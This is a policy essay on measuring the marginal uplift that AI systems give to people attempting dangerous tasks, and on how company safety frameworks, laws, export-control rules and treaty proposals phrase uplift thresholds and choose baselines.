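# Ranking dangerous AI capabilities by how much they add to what people can already do

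## What it means to rank a capability by what it adds

Marginal uplift is the gain in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do without it. Someone who wants to write malicious software already has search engines, textbooks, online forums and perhaps a friend who knows the subject. A system gives that person a lot of uplift if it gets them past a step where they would otherwise have failed, and little if it only repeats what those sources offer, however fluently. AI companies and government institutes use the idea mainly to judge whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks. One proposal for an international treaty on AI would use it more broadly, sorting capabilities into tiers by how much they add and placing the strictest obligations on those that add most. That would work only if someone can measure uplift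 well enough to base legal obligations on the result.

### Why a treaty would have tiers

A tier is a class of capabilities that carry the same obligations. Governments regulate dangerous technology in tiers because a single rule would be too harsh for mild cases or too lax for severe ones. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which precautions apply. It also notes that, without regulation, AI companies decide where the lines fall. The companies' published safety frameworks define tiers and thresholds differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so states that wanted common obligations would need their own rule.

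The obvious model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into civilian industry. It places toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients) on three lists called schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, sets out the factors that states weigh when placing a chemical on a schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and either a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities, even though some have served as weapons. The wording on toxicity weakens from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, from properties that "would" enable use as a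 weapon to ones that "could" and then "might".

A chemical's schedule determines which obligations apply to it. Inspectors may visit any declared Schedule 1 production facility, according to UK government guidance (2016), and member states may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other member states, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). But whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, not its schedule. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, as listed in *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department, DOSH. A mistake in the schedules therefore misdirects some inspections but doesn't exempt any weapon from the ban. An AI treaty with tiers but no general prohibition would lack this protection against mistakes in its tiers.

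General AI skills fit this model badly. Skill at finding software flaws could go in a high tier because attackers want it, or in a low one because every company that patches its own products wants it too. The same goes for programming, planning and explaining scientific papers. Nearly all use of these skills is legitimate, so the peaceful-use test gives the same result for each and can't rank them. The danger test also works poorly, because a chemical is equally toxic in anyone's hands, while the danger of a skill depends on who gains it and what that person could do before. The Convention's nearest counterpart is its rule for plants that make certain unscheduled organic chemicals. They must also declare themselves and accept inspection, and the UK government gives their versatility as the reason.

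*Article IV* of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It instead sorts training runs by how much computation they use. It leaves runs below 10^22 operations free of oversight, while runs above 10^24 may need a special exemption that takes a two-thirds vote. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure early. They consider capabilities a better proxy, and think direct estimates of risk would be ideal if they were not so unreliable. Uplift falls between capability and risk. Researchers can test for it, as they test for capability, but the result describes how the system changes what its user can do.

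### The vocabulary of a comparison

Every statement about uplift needs a baseline, meaning the resources a person is assumed to have without the AI system being judged. An uplift trial compares people who have the system with a control group who don't. The control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests. Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If people chose their own group, those who chose AI might already differ in skill or motivation from the rest, and that difference would be mixed up with the effect of the system.

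Suppose the researchers then count how many people in each group complete the task. Write p0 for the success rate in the control group and p1 for the rate in the group with AI. Two summaries are common:

- the difference in success rates, p1 − p0, in percentage points
- the risk ratio, p1 / p0, where 1 means no effect and 2 means that the system doubles the success rate

Both are estimates from a limited number of people, so a careful study attaches a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, commonly 95%. If researchers repeated the same trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With n people in each group, a standard approximation for the difference is

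(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[ p1(1 − p1)/n + p0(1 − p0)/n ]

The interval narrows as n grows, but slowly: halving its width takes four times as many people.

The word "uplift" has no single accepted meaning, so two states could sign a treaty that uses it and mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute uses it only for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in connection with weapons of mass destruction and gives no method for measuring it, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. The word also implies a gain, though access to AI can leave people no better off, or worse off.

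Marginal risk, a related term, is the extra risk a system creates relative to a stated baseline. It depends on how much uplift a person gets, how many people would try to cause the harm, how severe the harm would be and how strong the defences are.

### Two capabilities, two rankings

Two hypothetical capabilities each help people with a different dangerous task, and the two tasks are equally severe. Trials with 100 people in each group give the following results.

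| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability A | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | −2 to 12 points |
| Capability B | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 | 19 to 41 points |

A ranking by raw capability compares success rates with the system, so A, at 95%, goes into a higher tier than B, at 40%. A ranking by uplift puts B first, because B raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, or a factor of 4, while A raises it by 5 points, or a factor of 1.06. If 1,000 people attempted each task, A would add 50 successes to the 900 that would have happened anyway, and B would add 300 to the 100 that would have happened anyway. A treaty that restricted A would burden a tool that barely changes how many people succeed.

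The difference and the ratio give the same ranking here, but they can disagree. Suppose capability C lifts success from 1% to 5%. Its ratio of 5 puts it above B, but its difference of 4 points puts it below A. Because the choice of measure can change the ranking, a listing body has to choose one before it sees results. The difference is the better choice, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of added successes. Koessler and colleagues phrase their sample risk threshold this way, as a likelihood that must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If one counts failures, A looks stronger than B, because A halves the failure rate while B cuts it by a third. Neither measure includes severity, so a small difference on a very destructive task can matter more than a large one on a minor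 task.

Sample size matters as much as the choice of summary. With 20 people per group instead of 100, the interval for B widens to about 5 to 55 points and the interval for A to about −11 to 21. The 25-point gap between the two uplifts then has an interval of roughly −5 to 55, so the trials can no longer show that B adds more than A. Under the 2026 guidelines on trials, claims of a new causal effect should meet a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. At that level, even B's interval in the small trial would include zero.

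### Where the idea comes from

The notion took its best-known form in a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A policy brief of December 2023 had already urged people to consider the risk of such models relative to closed models or older technology, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recounts. Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the advice into a procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

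1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Present evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the situation in steps 2 and 3.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
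6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step addressed an omission in an October 2023 study, in which MIT researchers examined what a malicious user could learn about pandemic pathogens from an open model and advised policymakers to stop the spread of model weights. They did not compare the model's output with what the same user could find online. RAND and OpenAI then ran that comparison, and neither found that participants with language models did significantly better than participants with only the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a plain-language version of the Kapoor paper. Those trials tested models from before March 2024, so they don't show how much later models would help. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the models gave no advantage, because a confidence interval that includes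 zero may also include a sizeable gain.

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it against the six steps. Only the study on computer-generated child abuse imagery covered every step. Four studies (on targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons) gave no evidence of marginal risk, two gave some and one gave clear evidence. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not examine the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably matters more.

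Seven hand-picked studies are a small sample, and some were not meant to make such a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues themselves stress that an analysis can be incomplete without being flawed. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), relying on earlier work, says that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

Kapoor and colleagues also tried the procedure on two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for it and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged the risk from sexual images made of people without their consent to be considerable. The software judgment dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, so a listing body could not adopt it now without rechecking it. It still shows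 that a system may give attackers a great deal of uplift and add little marginal risk, if it helps the people fixing the flaws just as much.

The framework has gaps as a basis for a treaty. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that it gives steps without exact criteria for judging them. Two assessors could therefore follow it faithfully and reach different tiers. Kapoor and colleagues add that it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

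### What speaks for the axis, and what it leaves open

The main argument for ranking by uplift is that it targets harm the system causes. A model that recites biology from Wikipedia would score well on an exam but still land in a low tier, because the reader already had Wikipedia. Common tools escape regulation for the same reason. Ranking by uplift also avoids the problem that defeats the chemical schedules, since nobody has to decide whether programming is mostly a peaceful skill. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of company policies, considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general and says that comparing risks is generally easier than estimating total risk.

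The chemical schedules weigh danger against peaceful use, but uplift measures only the danger. A capability that helps criminals a lot can help doctors far more. Caputo and colleagues want assessments to include benefits alongside risks, but concede that nobody can yet measure them well enough for a fair comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) raises a more basic objection, calling uplift "not well defined". After trial runs, the study concluded that the context varies too much for formal hypothesis tests, and recommended describing in detail how people use the system. That may be good science, but a listing body has to put each capability in one tier, and a detailed description alone doesn't determine which.

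Ranking capabilities by uplift first requires choosing a baseline. This could be the tools available on a fixed past date or those available today, including earlier AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this choice.

The ranking depends just as much on who uses the system. The two rows in the table above could describe one system on one task, with experts as the participants in row A and novices in row B. The same capability would then belong in two tiers, unless the treaty specified whose success counts.

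Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe or written exercise that stands in for the dangerous one. A 30-point gain on a written plan may correspond to a smaller gain in the laboratory, or none, so a capability's rank depends on how much of the gain carries over.

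## Writing the criterion: how policies, laws and control lists phrase uplift

A written criterion for uplift has to specify who gains, at what task, compared with what, and by how much. If a treaty omits one of these parts, each assessor has to decide it for themselves.

AI companies have written the most detailed criteria so far, in the frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards to a model. Governments have adopted shorter ones. Export-control officials have long applied a related test to machines and materials.

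### Company thresholds for weapons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most recently in a version effective from 8 July 2026. CB-1 covers weapons that are not novel, and CB-2 covers novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. This wording specifies the person and the task but no baseline for measuring the help.

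CB-2 is more complete. The people helped are a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The task is the whole path from designing a novel weapon to using it, with consequences that could match or exceed those of COVID-19. For the baseline, a footnote gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The gain is large enough if the model replaces a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from a small pool of world-leading experts, perhaps hundreds of people.

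This wording measures the gain by comparing the model with a human specialist, so it needs no adjective to describe the gain's size. In principle, an assessor could compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. Nobody could run that trial on the real task, but assessors who disagreed would at least be disagreeing about the same fact. The drawback is that the threshold is high. A model could provide a great deal of uplift and still fall below it because the team still needed the specialist.

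Anthropic arrived at this wording by revising its policy. In its public list of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a threshold it added in March 2025 as covering capabilities that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. It revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely. The policy went through five versions between February and July 2026.

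OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts all four parts in one sentence. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI was still applying this version in September 2026, although it had announced a revision the month before in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

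CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold are similar, but they would classify some systems differently. Anthropic's wording covers help given to an engineering graduate who has never studied biology, while OpenAI's may not, because it requires a *relevant* background. A system that helps people make a weapon but not use it could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI also tests mainly biological capabilities and treats the results as indicators for chemistry, so a model's chemical tier may rest on biological evidence.

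The word "enables" is also ambiguous. Capability B in the earlier table passes the test if "enables" means making success much more likely, but fails if it means making possible what was impossible, because 10% of people already succeeded without AI.

OpenAI also uses an uplift test earlier in the process, to decide which areas of capability to track. One of its five conditions is that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools, for example those of 2021, and without advanced AI. The comparison covers the scale of the harm, the kind of person who causes it and the cost, so a system that made an attack much cheaper would count even if it made the attack no more likely to succeed. The condition also gives assessors a lot of discretion, because almost any outcome is new if they describe the actor and the budget narrowly enough.

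Other companies' criteria are shorter. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm combines the probability of an attack with its severity, so this wording comes closest to the ultimate purpose of a treaty. It is very hard to check, because an assessor would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed.

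Meta's February 2025 threshold covers models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe. According to GovAI, Meta counts a model only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model", but Meta does not explain how it applies the test. Taken literally, the wording means that if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be unique and both would fall below the threshold.

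Also in February 2025, Amazon chose as its criterion "material" uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools, for a user who is not an expert in the subject. In one of its tests, Amazon ties "material" to a number. GovAI points out that existing tools might include other companies' models, in which case every release by a rival raises the baseline. Microsoft explicitly compares its models with currently available open-weight models. These companies can rewrite their frameworks at will, so the 2025 wordings may change.

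### Thresholds with nobody to help

Companies often define their highest risk levels without comparing people with and without AI. OpenAI has a second threshold, "Critical", for models that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Models that reach it need safeguards during development as well as before release. In biology, a model can reach it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the engineering work on its own when connected to laboratory equipment, in which case there is no user whose performance could improve.

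The Critical threshold for cyber attack works the same way. A model reaches it if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet this threshold. It describes the ability as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition. A model that needed a person's help twice in a long attack would fit that description but might not meet the framework's threshold.

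Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attack. Its four thresholds cover non-novel weapons, novel weapons, untrustworthy AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. In April 2026 the company withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this decision did not come from the policy. It rates the weapons risk after safeguards as "very low but not negligible" for non-novel weapons and low "with substantial uncertainty" for novel ones. Neither rating gives the size of any uplift, so a treaty body could not use them to rank Mythos Preview against a rival model.

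OpenAI and Anthropic use different comparisons in their thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's High threshold is a clear uplift test, since the model's effect must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. One of the two routes to Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to automation, compared with both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

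In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which the two kinds of comparison conflict. In this case, AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress are declining, so the overall rate stays constant. Although the marginal uplift is very large, Anthropic decided not to treat the threshold as crossed, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration and a steady trend may continue. That choice is reasonable for its purpose, but under a treaty that ranked capabilities by uplift, the same case would have to count as crossing the threshold.

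### Declarations and laws

Governments have used the language of uplift since at least May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the non-binding Seoul Ministerial Statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from AI that can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in advancing the development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons. This wording specifies who is being helped and with what, but it leaves out help to states. It also gives no baseline for comparison and no measure of how much assistance is meaningful.

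The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact those actors can achieve. A system might do only one of these, letting many more people carry out a small attack or letting the same few people carry out a much larger one. A trial that counts successes would detect only the increase in the number of attackers. The Code gives no baseline for either change. It requires signatories to define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, so the tiers can differ between companies.

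California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to writing a baseline into law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident can involve a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The law excludes information that a model outputs if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model.

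Under the exclusion, the baseline includes search engines, textbooks and journals but not rival chatbots, so a company cannot avoid the definition by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. The baseline is not fixed to a date, so it grows as people publish more. It is unclear whether it includes AI output that someone has posted on an ordinary website, because the source is then both a public page and, indirectly, a foundation model.

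The exclusion also applies only to information. A novice who receives step-by-step correction gets something that no textbook offers, even if every fact in it is public. An inspector could treat that correction as similar in substance to the textbook, or as the expert-level assistance that the law covers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere. That version tied the baseline to a person's abilities, as an uplift trial does. SB 53 instead compares two pieces of text, which is easier to do in court but further from what uplift means.

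New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a different criterion, harm to at least 100 people that a model "caused or materially enabled". Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's definitions and also appear to have added the exclusion for public information. Descriptions of the 2025 bill still circulate, so the amended statute is the better source on that exclusion.

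Both OpenAI and Anthropic address these laws in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The Preparedness Framework's severity threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the threshold in California's SB 53 is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A trial result that matters under the Californian definition might therefore fall outside OpenAI's.

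### Availability elsewhere in export control

Export-control officials have to decide whether refusing to sell an item would deprive the buyer of anything. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and on civilian goods with military uses, has published criteria for choosing the civilian goods. An item qualifies if it is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members then weigh four further considerations:

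- whether the item is available from states outside the arrangement
- whether they can control its export effectively
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it
- whether another regime already controls it

The US Export Administration Regulations set out a formal procedure for deciding whether a controlled item is available abroad. The Commerce Department can find "foreign availability" if an item of comparable quality is actually available from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. Exporters can request a review and submit evidence. A positive finding favours lifting the control or granting a licence, but the government may keep the control for national security reasons.

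This test resembles marginal risk, since it compares the world with the control and the world without it. But it only assesses whether a restriction would work, so an item that anyone can buy elsewhere may come off the list even though it is as dangerous as before. The test also doesn't consider what the buyer can do with the item. A licensing officer would treat two machine tools of equal quality as interchangeable, even if one came with an instructor who could turn a beginner into a competent operator. The main concern with AI is that it can act as that instructor, which is why companies run trials with people instead of comparing specifications.

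The test could still help a treaty drafter. Wassenaar members look at availability outside the arrangement, because they can jointly withhold what only they possess. An AI treaty could likewise leave its members' closed models out of the baseline and count only what members can no longer withhold, such as open-weight models already in circulation. The US requirement of sufficient quantity, however, adds almost nothing for AI, since a single downloadable copy can supply everyone.

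In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the parameters of the most computationally demanding AI models. It exempted open-weight models, along with closed models that had taken less computation to train than the most demanding open-weight model. The release of a more demanding open-weight model could therefore have freed closed models from control. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so there is no record of how this changing threshold would have worked.

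The requirement of a clear and objective specification is harder to meet for uplift. Control lists describe goods by measurable properties, such as how accurately a machine tool can position its cutting head, and an inspector can measure the same machine again next year. Uplift depends on the model, the user, the task and the baseline, so repeating the measurement requires new participants as well as the same model.

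### Red lines and treaty proposals

The best-known proposals for international limits on AI do not sort capabilities into tiers by uplift. A March 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, comes close. One of the red lines it set in Beijing is that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This rule is about uplift, but it sets a single limit and has no baseline. The statement's red line on cyber attack covers what a system can do autonomously and does not mention what it adds to people's abilities. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal of September 2025, urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026 and left the thresholds to them.

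Other proposals use different measures. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* sorts training runs by computation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each threshold. Perplexity is useful for a treaty because anyone with the model and the same text can recalculate it. But it doesn't measure how much a model helps someone do a task, so it can't distinguish a model that helps people make weapons from an equally fluent one whose developer removed that knowledge.

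Anthropic's policy is the closest thing to a tiered scheme based on uplift. It lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at each threshold. For CB-1, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its parameters will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For CB-2, the argument must also hold against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic would like third parties to judge these arguments and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. It does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally, and the scheme covers only two thresholds in one field. A treaty would have to extend the scheme to other capabilities and find a way to compare thresholds across fields.

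### The wordings side by side

| Text | Who gains | Task | Compared with | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Develop and use a novel weapon | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
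| OpenAI, High | Novices with a relevant background | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful", and enough to enable |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause harm with weapons of mass destruction | Not stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Not stated | Carry out a catastrophic scenario | A world without this particular model | "Uniquely enable" |
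| Amazon | Non-experts | Produce and use weapons of mass destruction | Public research and existing tools | "Material" |
| Seoul statement | Non-state actors | Develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | "Meaningfully assist" |
| EU Code | Malicious actors | Develop, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction | Not stated | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact |
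| SB 53 | Anyone | Create or release weapons of mass destruction | Public information from sources other than foundation models | "Expert-level" help that contributes "materially" |
| Beijing red line | "Actors" | Design weapons of mass destruction | Not stated | "Substantially increase" |

Half the rows have no stated baseline, and almost all of them express the size of the gain with an adjective or adverb. "Significant" is the most misleading, because it has a technical meaning in statistics. A statistician calls an effect significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, however small the effect is. Capability A's gain of 5 points was not significant in a trial with 100 people per group. With 1,000 per group, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 7 points and the same gain would be significant. An inspector who takes the word to mean "large" would dismiss A in both trials.

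"Material" is used in two senses. Amazon uses it for the size of a gain, while in SB 53 "materially contribute" describes the link between a model and a harm. A model could therefore contribute materially to a disaster under SB 53 by supplying one necessary step, even if it raised the user's overall chance of success very little. "Meaningful" has no settled technical sense in statistics or law. One inspector might apply it to any help that changes the outcome for someone, and another only to help that changes what most novices can do.

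These words also occur alongside other vague terms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores involve judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by one of the team, but readers can check the wording of the thresholds themselves. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but vague thresholds make violations harder to prove, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

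Drafters could avoid much of this ambiguity by replacing adjectives with numbers. For example, a criterion could place a system in a given tier if people with a science degree but no laboratory training succeed at a specified proxy task at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher with the system than with internet access and no foundation model. Inspectors could still disagree about whether the task was a good proxy, or whether the testers had drawn out the model's full ability, but not about what the criterion requires.

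Numerical thresholds can be ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic described its research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic, readers could take this to mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April the company specified that it meant capabilities. It now also gives the example that if effective computation normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. When Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

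## Choosing the baseline and dealing with its drift

Assessors can rate the same model as a large advance or a trivial one, depending on what they compare it with. The main possible baselines are a world without AI, the tools available in a fixed year, the developer's previous model, the best model released by another developer, and a human expert.

| Baseline | Question it answers | How it changes |
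|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | How much has AI as a whole added to what people can do? | Stays the same, but becomes harder to recreate |
| Tools of a fixed year | How much has AI added since that year? | Stays the same, but becomes harder to recreate |
| Developer's previous model | What did this release change? | Rises with the developer's own releases |
| Best rival or open-weight model | What would withholding this model achieve? | Rises when anyone releases something better |
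| Human expert | Can the model replace a specialist? | Changes slowly |

### What each baseline is good for

An assessor can estimate the no-AI baseline without running a trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits a risk scenario into parameters and first estimates each one for a world without language models. The estimates draw on case studies, incident reports and how often similar events have happened, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. The marginal risk is the change in risk when language models are added to the scenario. The approach depends on a historical record, so it suits common crimes better than attacks that almost never happen. It also has no baseline for scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because those cannot occur without AI. A treaty that ranked capabilities by uplift would need a separate rule for these scenarios.

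A fixed year is easier to write into a treaty, but the choice of year matters. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, while the 2023 baseline that Anthropic gives as an example comes after it. Help that a 2023 chatbot could provide therefore counts as uplift under OpenAI's baseline and as background under Anthropic's example.

The developer's previous model is the natural baseline for deciding whether earlier safety tests still apply. The UK's AI Security Institute used this baseline in 2024 to assess an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an example that GovAI cites. But a developer could keep each release's improvement below a threshold by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

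Comparing a model with the best one already available shows a regulator what restricting the model would achieve, but not how dangerous either model is. If attackers can switch to an equally good model, withholding this one changes little.

The human-expert baseline compares the model itself with a person. It suits a criterion such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace a specialist. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines must become more rigorous and transparent to allow meaningful comparisons between people and models, and they provide a checklist for reporting these baselines.

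### How small steps add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' published safety policies were inconsistent about which one applied. They worry mainly about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each new model can then look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found developers using different baselines, and warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected.

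Suppose a treaty puts a model in its top tier if the model at least doubles the user's chance of success, and each release multiplies that chance by 1.15. On a moving baseline, which compares each model with the one before, every release scores 1.15 and none reaches 2. On a fixed baseline, the nth release scores 1.15^n. The last column assumes that 10% of people succeed without AI.

| Release | Score on a moving baseline | Score on a fixed baseline | Success rate |
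|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 1.15 | 2.01 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 1.15 | 3.06 | 30.6% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 4.05 | 40.5% |

Measured against the fixed baseline, the fifth release crosses the threshold, and the tenth is at about four times the starting point. By then the system is roughly equivalent to capability B from the earlier example, which raised success from 10% to 40%, but an assessor using the moving baseline would never have flagged it. If the threshold were instead a rise of 20 percentage points over the fixed baseline, the eighth release would be the first to cross it.

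Real releases don't improve by a constant factor, and growth has to stop before the success rate reaches 100%. The problem remains, though, because any number of steps will pass if each one falls below the threshold. A moving baseline is still useful as an alarm for a large jump in a single release.

A moving baseline also makes trials much harder to run, because each one has to detect a smaller difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, researchers need about 6,700 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 11.5% from one of 10%, but only about 190 to distinguish 20.1% from 10%. A trial of ordinary size would therefore usually find no significant difference between one release and the next, even if the total gain across releases was large and easy to detect.

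Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, become more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the hardest to turn into a treaty obligation, because it is unclear who must act when the combined risk is too high but each model's contribution is small. GovAI offers an analogy from liability law. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. A treaty could similarly impose obligations on every developer whose model exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of whose release made the difference.

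### When a rival sets the baseline

Some companies let their rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. In an October 2025 GovAI brief, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the policy more broadly allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its 2026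 revisions may have changed this wording.

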